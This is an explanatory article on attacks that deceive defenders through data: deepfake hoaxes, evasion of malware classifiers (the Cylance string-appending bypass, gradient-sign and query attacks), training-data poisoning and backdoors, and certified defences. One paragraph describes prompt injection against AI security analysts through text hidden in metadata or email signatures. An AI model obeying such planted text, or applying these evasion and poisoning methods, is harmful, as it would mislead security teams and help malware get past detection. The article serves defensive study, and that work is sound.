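# Fake data and induced misclassification as cyber attacks on defenders

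## How data can be used to deceive a defender

Fake data and induced misclassification are ways to attack a defender through the information the defender relies on. A defender is any person or program that uses data to protect systems or people, such as a security analyst reading logs, a grid operator watching meters, or a radiologist examining a scan. The attacker wants the defender to reach a wrong conclusion, for example that a harmful file is safe or that an emergency is under way, and may be able to cause this without breaking into anything.

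On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England. Nobody reported damage, but a photograph soon spread on social media that appeared to show a badly broken railway bridge in Lancaster. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), the rail operator Network Rail stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected it for safety, and 32 passenger and freight services ran late. The bridge was intact. Many people suspected that the picture came from an AI image generator, but two weeks later nobody had verified its origin, according to *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS.

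Network Rail's decision was sensible given what it knew. A ninety-minute delay is much less harmful than a train running onto a broken bridge, and a forger can exploit that imbalance.

### Evasion, poisoning and fabricated data

Attackers have three main routes to a wrong conclusion, and each requires access to something different.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer. A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes, such as malicious and harmless files. The attacker leaves the classifier unchanged and needs to control only the input, which is often easy because the author of a malicious program can rewrite it at will. In 2019, researchers found a way to make Cylance's AI antivirus classify malware as harmless.

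In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters training data so that the classifier learns something false. The resulting errors can fall on inputs that the attacker never touches. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an early example against spam filters. In 2008, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary words as suspicious and blocked more legitimate mail.

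Some poisoning attacks install a backdoor, a planted rule that makes a model err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the false label. To use a backdoor, an attacker must tamper with the training data and later get the trigger into an input.

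Fabricated data are false records, readings, images or text made to pass as real. The attacker needs a way to get them to the defender, such as a social media feed, a telephone line, a sensor or a shared collection of reports. The victim is often a person. *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hoaxers increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects to make false emergency calls believable.

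Some security teams use an AI analyst, a language model that examines files, alerts or logs. A forged log can mislead an AI analyst much as it would mislead a human one. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola et al., 2025) lists file metadata, email signatures and document footnotes among the places where an attacker could put such text. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. Like evasion, prompt injection takes place after training and alters only what the model reads.

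### Two ways of classifying the attacks

*Weaponized AI for Cyber Attacks*, a survey by Yamin, Ullah and colleagues whose newest examples date from 2020, names three kinds of AI-powered attack: data misclassification, synthetic data generation and data analysis. Misclassification, in their usage, covers both evasion and poisoning, with examples including altered traffic signs, a poisoned recommendation system and network traffic that an intrusion detector lets through. Synthetic data generation corresponds to fabricated data, although Yamin and colleagues add that the 16 generators they list can also help build more robust AI. Data analysis mostly means tools that help an attacker search, for instance by matching faces across social media or scanning a network for weaknesses.

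The survey's categories overlap. Its list of data-analysis tools includes a program that generates malware meant to get past detectors, which is evasion, and another that generates fake internet domains. A system for tampering with medical scans appears under both misclassification and synthetic data. The scheme is still useful because it treats deceiving a classifier and deceiving a person as parts of one problem.

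The NIST taxonomy is narrower and more precise. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur, what the attacker controls and knows, and the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to make a system useless, obtain false answers that serve some purpose, or extract private information. With models that generate content, an attacker may also want to get around restrictions on their use. The March 2025 edition is still current, although NIST has flagged an error on the page where the index of attacks begins.

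That index has no entry for fabricated data aimed at people, because the taxonomy covers only attacks on machine learning. For example, in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, with methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues count these as evasion because the target was a face recognition system, so the taxonomy would not cover the same deepfake shown to a bank clerk.

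### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A typical classifier does not go straight from input to verdict. It computes a score, in security usually a number that rises with suspicion, and compares the score with a threshold. The simplest kind of score is linear:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x values describe features of the input, such as a file's size or whether it contains a certain piece of code. Each weight w, learned from examples, sets how much one of those values counts, and b is a constant. If the score is above the threshold, the classifier flags the input.

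A false positive is a harmless input flagged as an attack, and a false negative is an attack passed as harmless. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a company that scans a million harmless files a day will get 1,000 false alarms. Security work needs very low rates of both errors, but Vassilev and colleagues observe that trying to meet all such demands at once leaves models more open to attack.

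Attackers can benefit from both false negatives and false positives. A malware author wants a false negative. The 2008 spam caused false positives in the filters that learned from it, and the bridge photograph caused the human equivalent. False positives waste effort, and enough of them may lead people to ignore a warning system or switch it off.

### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a detector describes a file with 1,000 values and computes its score as a weighted sum of them, where each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. It flags any file that scores above 0, and a certain malicious file scores 3. The attacker can change each value by at most 0.05. Changing one value by that much moves the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. But if the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, every change lowers the score. The score then falls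 by 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, from 3 to −2, and the detector passes the file.

Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect, because most of them would cancel out. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the typical shift would be about 0.16 (0.005 × √1,000). A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. If the limit on each change is ε, the average size of a weight is m and the number of inputs is n, the largest possible shift is εmn. This shift grows with n even though ε stays fixed. With 10 inputs instead of 1,000, the shift in the example would be only 0.05.

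A deep neural network has no single list of weights that fixes what each input does to the result. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with a gradient, which gives the general formula for the change η:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and J the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and each value then moves by ε in the direction that makes the answer worse. Attackers can compute the gradient quickly with backpropagation, the same procedure developers use to train networks. The formula reproduces the calculation above exactly for a linear model but is an approximation for a deep network.

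Goodfellow and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits by changing pixel values, which ranged from 0 to 1, by ε = 0.25. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered digits. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is large, though people can still read the digits easily. They also changed a network's classification of a photograph with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

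It is less clear why the method works on deep networks. The authors argued that such networks behave almost linearly, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted at the time. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict it. Ordinary inputs and their attacked versions did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the network was less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. The attack succeeds whether or not the explanation is correct, but the sum for 1,000 weights is a proof only for linear scores.

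Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a defence called adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels. It cut the maxout network's error on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise gave no comparable protection, with error rates of 86.2 per cent for one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent for another. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 81.4 per cent. Vassilev and colleagues still count adversarial training among the most promising defences, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

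An attacker has less freedom to alter security data than photographs. A pixel can take almost any value, but an altered program must still run and altered network traffic must still follow its protocol. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which methods from image recognition, applied directly to such data, produced examples that could not exist in practice. To fool a malware classifier, an attacker needs changes that lower the score without breaking the program.

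### What the attacker knows

The gradient-sign formula requires the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these parameters and full knowledge of the rest of the system. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how well a system withstands the worst possible opponent. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model is built but can usually submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

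An attacker who doesn't have the gradient can use queries instead. If the system returns a score, the attacker can change one input value slightly, see how much the score changes, and repeat this for the other values. For the 1,000-value detector, that would take 1,001 queries, including one for the unchanged file. If the system returns only a verdict, the attacker can search for the boundary where the verdict changes and move along it. More efficient methods exist for both cases, and Vassilev and colleagues say recent ones usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

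An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to craft inputs that it misclassifies, and then use those inputs against the real target. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Yamin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by three companies this way. The misclassification rates were 84.24 per cent at MetaMind, 96.19 per cent at Amazon and 88.94 per cent at Google. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection once outsiders can query it.

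Knowing the defence matters as much to an attacker as knowing the model. An adaptive attacker knows what protection is in place and designs the attack around it. Many published defences worked only until someone tested them against an adaptive attack. Vassilev and colleagues mention one group of researchers who got past 13 defences and another who bypassed 10 methods of detecting altered inputs.

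An attacker who fabricates data benefits from knowing what the defender expects. For example, a fake picture of a collapsed bridge is far more believable on the night of an earthquake.

### How generative models produce plausible data

A generative model is a model that produces new data resembling the data it was trained on. Three designs are especially relevant to forgery.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images of faces. The discriminator estimates which samples in a mixture of real and generated ones are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. If training goes well, the generated samples become hard to tell from real ones. The word "adversarial" refers to this contest and, as Schröer and colleagues stress, does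 not imply malice. Researchers have used a GAN to add tumours to medical scans and to remove them.

One way to measure the generator's progress is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the distribution p of the real data with the distribution q of the generated data:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose half of the real images show men and half show women, while a generator produces images of men 90 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence on this one feature is about 0.51. When the generator also reaches an even split, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the divergence is 0. Yamin and colleagues wrongly state that training increases the divergence towards an ideal score of 1. The error does not affect their classification of attacks, but it is a reason to take technical results from the original papers.

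Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate the noise in each result. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually subtracts the noise it estimates. A written description can guide the process. The model can also regenerate one region of a real photograph and keep the rest, so a forger who wants to show a damaged bridge needs to generate only the damage.

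A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Yamin and colleagues gave an early system the words "Fake news generated by AI is", and it continued with "icky" and drifted into advice about blogging. Current models write fluent reports in whatever format a user asks for.

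In all three designs, basic training rewards resemblance to real examples but does not check whether the bridge really fell or whether the events in a report took place. A forger wants plausible data, and a defender who judges data by how normal they look is relying on the property these models reproduce best.

### Where AI is necessary to the attack

Schröer and colleagues distinguish attacks that target AI from attacks that use it. An attack can do both, as when a GAN generates malware samples to get past a malware classifier, but attacks often do only one. Evasion and poisoning, as defined above, require the defender, but not the attacker, to use a learning system. The gradient-sign method is a short calculation, and real attackers may use even cruder methods. Researchers who examined inputs that had confused a commercial phishing-page detector found that the attackers had cropped, masked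 or blurred images and had not used optimisation.

Among attacks that use AI, Schröer and colleagues distinguish those that AI amplifies from those that were impossible without it. Most attacks using fabricated data are of the amplified kind. People doctored photographs and made hoax emergency calls long before generative models existed, but both now take less skill and time. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) reports that less than 30 seconds of recorded speech is now enough to clone a voice.

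Cases that require AI are rarer. The best candidate that Erukude and colleagues describe is a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong, in which criminals used deepfakes of a company's chief financial officer and other staff to stage a video meeting. The company lost about US$25 million. An impersonator could have managed a telephone call without AI, but could hardly have faked a video meeting with several people the victim knew.

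Some attacks on defenders involve no AI on either side. In false data injection, an attacker alters sensor readings so that a control system miscalculates the state of the physical process. Ordinary algebra can be enough to do this to a power grid.

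## Malware that an AI antivirus took for harmless software: Cylance, 2019

In the 2019 attack on Cylance's antivirus, only the defender used AI. Researchers at an Australian security firm copied text from a video game, added it to the end of malicious files, and found that the antivirus then classified most of those files as harmless.

The added text did not change what the malware did, because Windows ignores extra data at the end of a program file. Cylance's classifier, however, counted that data as part of the file. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder explained the danger in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that tracks software flaws. Attackers did not have to rewrite their malware, so even unskilled ones could disguise any malicious program they had.

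### How the text changed the verdict

CylancePROTECT, the company's product for businesses, examined program files with a neural network. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the network used 7,000 features of each file. Some described the file's structure, such as the number of sections (the blocks that make up a program file). Many others depended on which strings, or runs of readable text, the file contained. Scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. Adding the game's text to a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, raised its score from −852 to 999.

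Strings were a convenient target because anyone can add text to any file, while reducing the number of sections takes work specific to each program. The researchers chose this game because Cylance had put it on a short list of exceptions, which could override the network's verdict for certain families of programs. They guessed that Cylance had created the exceptions after false positives and had later retrained the network to accept the same programs, so that it gave too much weight to text found in them. If they were right, Cylance's effort to reduce false positives had made it easier to get malware past the network.

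Finding the weakness took close study of the product's code, but exploiting it afterwards took almost no skill, and nobody had to calculate a gradient.

### How often it worked

Skylight Cyber first tried the ten kinds of malware that the non-profit Center for Internet Security listed as the most common in May 2019, and counted all ten as successes. It then tested 384 malicious files from online collections, of which at best 340 (88.54 per cent) passed as harmless. The added text came to about 60 kilobytes.

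Other accounts give lower figures. The CERT Coordination Center put the reported success rate at about 85 per cent, and Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, gave 84 per cent. These figures may be for files to which the researchers had added the text only once, since repeating it raised the rate. Cylance's internal testing gave 50 per cent. The warning gives no details of that test, so it is unclear whether Cylance used different malware, different text or a stricter measure of success.

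The difference between the two rates matters less to an attacker than it seems, because someone with four malicious programs, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of passing, would get at least one through about 94 per cent of the time. Spring and Householder concluded that an attack would take little effort at either rate.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that this was a "universal bypass". It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and pointed out that CylancePROTECT also monitored memory and controlled scripts. Skylight Cyber had run some of the altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing had blocked them. However, the 88.54 per cent figure measures how often the classifier gave a wrong verdict, and Skylight Cyber did not say how many of the 384 files it ran.

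### The repair

Skylight's researchers published on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first, which Loeb called irresponsible. Three days later, BlackBerry announced a fix with three parts:

- The parser, the component that extracts features from a file, now had controls to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- The model could now detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight.
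- Cylance had removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to check the result. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), SE Labs altered samples of common malware with Skylight's technique and others, and the updated classifier detected them all. The announcement, dated 6 September, omits the number of samples and the false positive rate. A day later, Skylight Cyber reported that the original bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. Its researchers had no access to the business edition, which SE Labs had tested, so the two reports do not conflict.

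The CERT Coordination Center expected the underlying weakness to persist. Spring and Householder accepted that the patch should stop the particular strings and make similar ones harder to find. But they thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", because Cylance's model resembled neural networks that researchers had already deceived in face recognition and self-driving cars. They were arguing by analogy, and added that they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits an attacker.

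### What an attacker can change in a file

Research on altered images usually limits the size of the change, because a person must still see the same picture. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a fraudulent email with a bank's logo, which the reader must recognise but the spam filter must not. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program in this way, so its author can add as many bytes as they like, provided the program still works.

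This requirement makes some changes much easier than others. Ready-made tools can add sections to a program automatically, but removing an imported function (a Windows function that the program calls) usually requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have.

The gradient-sign calculation can also produce combinations of feature values that no real file has. Suppose one feature counts the strings in a file and another gives their total length. An attacker might calculate that a file with no strings and 500 characters of string text would pass, but no such file can exist.

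*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) dealt with both constraints in an attack on detectors that judge a program by its behaviour. These detectors examine the sequence of a program's API calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. The researchers only added calls, since deleting or changing one could break the malware. They also found that a program may produce different sequences each time it runs, so a change calculated for one run can fail on the next. Their method therefore took several runs into account.

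The attack succeeded up to 99 per cent of the time against two detectors and needed an average of 27 extra calls. The alterations damaged some of the malware, but 89 per cent of samples kept their original behaviour, so the need to keep the program working did not prevent the attack.

Network traffic imposes similar limits. An attacker can pad messages, delay them or send extra ones, but the messages that carry the attack must still arrive. Many features of the traffic also depend on one another. For example, the total amount of data must equal the number of packets multiplied by their average size. Unlike the author of a file, the attacker controls only one side of the exchange. The CERT Coordination Center nevertheless cited some evidence that deceiving classifiers of network traffic is still relatively easy.

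### A score that added text cannot lower

Suppose a detector flags any file that scores 3 or more, and a malicious file scores 5. The detector has learned that certain strings are typical of harmless software, and each one subtracts 0.5. Adding four of these strings to the file lowers its score to 3, which the detector still flags, but adding a fifth lowers it to 2.5, and the file passes.

A monotonic classifier prevents this kind of evasion because its malware score can never fall when a feature value rises. If the score is linear, this means that no weight can be negative. Adding harmless strings therefore cannot lower the score, and the file in the example stays at 5 or above however much text the attacker adds.

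The protection also depends on which features the classifier uses. Adding text to a file cannot lower a count of its strings, but it can lower a proportion. If 10 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 100 bytes with other values cuts that value's share from 10 to 5 per cent. If the classifier treats a high share as suspicious, the attacker can lower the score by adding data, even though the classifier is monotonic.

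Gimenez and colleagues put these conditions into a formal definition. Let M be the set of changes available to the attacker, and write P ⪯ P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′. Let φ(P) be the program's feature values, f the function that computes a score from them, and τ the threshold. The detector is robust if, whenever P ⪯ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ ⟹ f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

In other words, a program that the detector flags stays flagged after any number of the permitted changes. Their Proposition 1 states that a detector is robust if it meets two conditions:

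1. The attacker's changes can never lower a feature value, so P ⪯ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
2. The classifier f is monotonic.

Every feature of P′ is at least as high as the same feature of P, by the first condition. The score of P′ is therefore at least as high as the score of P, by the second condition. So if P reaches the threshold, P′ does too.

The guarantee covers only malware that the detector recognised in its original form, and only changes that belong to M. An attacker with the source code might be able to remove imported functions and so lower the value of a feature that the designer thought was safe. The definition also places no limit on false positives, so a detector that flagged every file would satisfy it.

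Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier working on suitably transformed features. A designer who wants this kind of guarantee therefore cannot avoid monotonicity, but may be able to find features that reduce its drawbacks.

The drawback of a monotonic classifier is that it cannot use evidence that a program is harmless. For example, a harmless backup program might score 3.5 because it reads many files and sends them over a network, as some malware does. An ordinary classifier might subtract 1 for strings typical of a reputable software company and pass the program at 2.5. A monotonic classifier has to leave the score at 3.5, which causes a false positive. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 would fix this but would also let through any malware that scores between 3 and 4.

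### ERDALT and the cost of robustness

ERDALT, a variant by the same authors, learns which features an attacker can lower. Suppose the attacker can replace one Windows function with another that does the same job. This lowers the first function's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1. Because a replacement in one direction or the other can lower either count, a detector cannot safely use them separately, but it can safely use their sum, which does not change.

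ERDALT looks for such combinations in examples of attacked files. Its first layer, L, forms weighted sums of the original features, and training pushes L towards sums that no known attack can lower. A monotonic network then computes the score. If δ₁ to δₙ are the effects of the attacker's successive changes on the features, then

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

The inequality holds if each term is zero or positive. This proves robustness only if there are finitely many possible effects δ, the designer knows all of them in advance, and training succeeds for every one. In practice the designer has only a sample of attacks, so the authors call ERDALT "empirically robust" and do not claim a certificate for it.

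To measure the trade-off, Gimenez and colleagues tested detectors on 4,611 harmless and 55,000 malicious Windows programs. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect detector. To test robustness, they ran eight attacks, limited to 60 seconds each, on 200 malicious files that the detector had recognised. Robustness is the share of these files that no attack got past the detector.

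The detectors used either EMBER, a standard set of 2,381 features, or 40 features chosen because they are hard for an attacker to manipulate without source code. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine many decision trees, which sort files through a series of yes-or-no tests.

| Detector | Features | Detection (AUC) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
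| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest with adversarial training | EMBER | 97.6% | about 95% |
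| Random forest without features that known attacks lower | EMBER | 95.2% | 100% |

Making the trees monotonic did not help with EMBER's features, because many of them are proportions or other values that an attacker can lower. With the 40 chosen features, monotonic trees stopped every attack, as Proposition 1 predicts, but detected malware poorly. Ordinary trees with the same 40 features did almost as well against the attacks and detected far more malware, though without guaranteed protection.

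ERDALT improved on the plain neural network in both respects, but a random forest trained without the features that the known attacks could lower did even better. A random forest with adversarial training also had a higher AUC than ERDALT and almost the same robustness. These results support careful feature selection more than ERDALT's design. However, all the learned defences had access to 1,033 attacked files, and a new kind of attack might lower features that the attacks in those examples left unchanged.

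### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a different kind of guarantee. The defender makes many randomly damaged copies of a file, classifies each copy and takes a vote. An attacker's small change will be missing from many copies, so it can affect only part of the vote.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, damage the copies by deleting each byte with probability p. Suppose an attacker adds r bytes to a malicious file. In a share pʳ of the copies, all the added bytes disappear, and what is left is the same as a damaged copy of the original. If a share μ of the original's copies received the verdict "malicious", at least μpʳ of the altered file's copies will too. With a simple majority vote, the verdict is safe as long as

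μpʳ ≥ 1/2

If p is 0.995 and the original vote was unanimous, the largest possible r is 138. The paper also proves a similar bound, with the same maximum, for attackers who also delete or replace bytes.

On one collection of Windows programs, deleting 99.5 per cent of the bytes reduced accuracy on unaltered files modestly, from 98.9 to 96.5 per cent, and gave a median guarantee against changes of up to 137 bytes. At best, 91 per cent of files received a correct verdict that no change of up to 128 bytes could overturn. Deleting 99.9 per cent raised the median guarantee to 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7 per cent. On a second collection, accuracy fell from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent for a guarantee of only 68 bytes.

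Researchers disagree about whether such small guarantees are useful. Huang and colleagues applied a set of detection rules used in industry to sample files and found that 83 per cent of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. They also argue that many attacks work by repeated small edits, which gives the attacker a reason to make as few as possible. Gimenez and colleagues consider limits on the size of an attacker's changes unrealistic for malware, and the Cylance case supports them. To guarantee a verdict against 60,000 added bytes, the defender would have to delete all but about 12 bytes in every million, which would leave almost nothing to classify.

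Smoothing can help beyond the guaranteed distance. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and the smoothed classifier had the lowest rate of successful attacks against four of them.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection*, a later paper by Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), shows the effect of smoothing on false alarms more clearly. The experiment applied smoothing to MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file, by adding random noise to its internal representation of those bytes. Accuracy on unaltered files fell slightly, from 98.70 to 98.33 per cent. The share of flagged files that were harmless fell from 1.88 to 0.51 per cent, but the share of malware that MalConv missed rose from 0.74 to 2.89 per cent.

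The same experiment provides less evidence of resistance to attack. When the researchers added noise to 40 per cent of the feature groups in a second classifier, based on EMBER features, the unprotected version detected 86.97 per cent of the malware and the smoothed version 99.62 per cent. But random noise is much weaker than changes chosen by an attacker. The researchers also used a tool that rewrites a program's code while keeping its function. The unprotected classifier detected 99.80 per cent of the rewritten malware, so smoothing could improve detection very little. Their guarantee is also doubtful, because it uses a formula for noise on every input value, while their method adds noise to only a tenth of the features it retains.

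### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Neither adversarial training nor a second detector that looks for signs of tampering is guaranteed to work. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, re-examined seven published defences of these kinds using 23,196 Android apps. They described each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. Their attacker knew everything about the classifier and any second detector, and used a new method designed to change as few features as possible.

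The table shows the undefended network and four of the defences. Where there is a second detector, any app it flags as suspicious counts as malicious. The last two columns give the share of attacked malware that the system still caught.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | False positives | Caught after up to 10 changes | Caught with no limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.38% | 3.13% | 5.25% | 0% |
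| Adversarial training on one attack | 96.24% | 6.45% | 48.65% | 0.55% |
| Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks | 94.86% | 9.61% | 76.68% | 3.38% |
| Second detector (DLA) | 97.18% | 4.28% | 8.80% | 0% |
| Second detector with adversarial training (PAD-SMA) | 94.43% | 10.43% | 63.66% | 5.44% |

Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks made the network harder to fool, raising the number of features a typical successful attack changed from 4 to 30. It also roughly tripled the false positive rate, from about 31,000 false alarms per million harmless files, already enough to overwhelm most security teams, to about 96,000.

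Against PAD-SMA, 3.32 per cent of attacks succeeded when the attacker was unaware of the second detector, but 94.56 per cent succeeded when the attacker designed the changes to get past both detectors. Earlier tests with 15 other attacks had suggested that the system's accuracy would stay above 83.45 per cent. DLA, a different second detector that examines activity inside the main network, failed to stop 94.17 per cent of attacks even when the attacker did not know about it.

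These success rates are a worst case. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the attacker full knowledge and changed feature values rather than actual apps, and some of the attacks could fail once the changes have to be made in a working app. The results are still a reason for caution about the 95 per cent robustness that Gimenez and colleagues found for adversarial training, because the attacks in that test lasted at most a minute and had no access to the model's parameters.

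### Layered detection in practice

The second detectors in the Android tests used the same app features as the main classifier, so a single set of changes could defeat both. Layers that use different evidence are harder to defeat together. The CERT Coordination Center advised companies to check downloads at the network, web proxy or email server as well as on the computer. It also advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Skylight Cyber recommended a similar mixture, using AI mainly for unknown threats and older methods to check its verdicts.

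Neither gave error rates for such a system, but a simple calculation shows the benefits and limits of layering. Suppose altered malware gets past the classifier half the time, as in Cylance's internal test, and a second layer independently catches 60 per cent of what the classifier misses. The share that gets through falls from 50 to 20 per cent. But if each layer wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless files, the two together will flag almost 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but an attacker who can test files against both will look for changes that defeat both.

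Monotonic classifiers are also useful in a layered product, which can combine their verdicts with those of more accurate but less robust models. Microsoft added monotonic models to Defender's antivirus to make evasion harder. In a description of Defender's detection engines, Microsoft lists them alongside models specialised for particular file types and features.

Attackers can adapt to these systems without a researcher's knowledge of them. According to Microsoft, malware authors have commonly tested new versions of their malware offline against antivirus products, adjusting the malware until it escaped detection. Yang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Breaking the Black Box* (September 2026) that altered malware evaded the static scanning of 11 commercial antivirus products 83.78 per cent of the time on average. They did not test the products' other layers, such as behaviour monitoring.

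## Detectors corrupted through their training data: the VirusTotal case

Cylance's own retraining may have accidentally taught its network to treat a video game's text as a sign that a file is safe. An attacker who can get files into a detector's training data might cause a similar mistake on purpose. A suspected attempt from 2020 involved VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and see how dozens of antivirus products classify it.

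MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit research organisation, lists the case as "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived on VirusTotal within a short time. They had equivalent strings, code that was 74 to 98 per cent similar, and the same compile time (the recorded moment a program was built). The researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one ransomware file into many variants. Most of the variants would not run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as the same ransomware.

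MITRE adds that the variants poisoned the data used to train classifiers to recognise this family, but this is an inference. The entry contains no evidence that any detector got worse. It names no affected detector, gives no before-and-after error rates, cites no published report and lists the attacker as unknown.

The motive is also unclear, because someone who was only testing whether metame could hide ransomware from antivirus products might have uploaded the same files. The labels were arguably correct, since a broken copy of ransomware still consists mostly of ransomware code. The variants could still have done harm if a detector learned to rely on details they happened to share, such as the compile time, and then missed other samples or flagged harmless programs.

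### How outside data reaches a detector

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how antivirus companies get their training data. A good malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, partly because harmless software is so varied. Companies therefore take files from services that accept submissions from anyone, and add smaller collections they have vetted themselves. The services label each file by running a pool of antivirus products on it. Few companies could check so many labels by hand.

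Copying labels from antivirus products offers some protection, because an attacker cannot submit malware marked as harmless. The attacker has to use files that the products will label correctly, and researchers call this a clean-label attack. But copying can also spread mistakes. If some products follow the verdicts of others, agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than if each had judged the file independently.

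Spam filters learn from messages that users report or that the filter has already sorted. If an organisation retrains its filter every week on everyone's mail, an attacker can add training data just by sending email. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, was also vulnerable because it retrained automatically on its Twitter conversations. In 2016, a coordinated group of users taught it abusive language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Tay was not a security tool, and the damage to it was easy to see, unlike in the VirusTotal case.

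Attackers may poison a detector for different reasons. One may want to make it so unreliable that people stop using it, and another may want it to flag particular harmless items, such as a competitor's messages. A malware author is more likely to want a backdoor that lets through only their own programs.

### Making a detector unreliable

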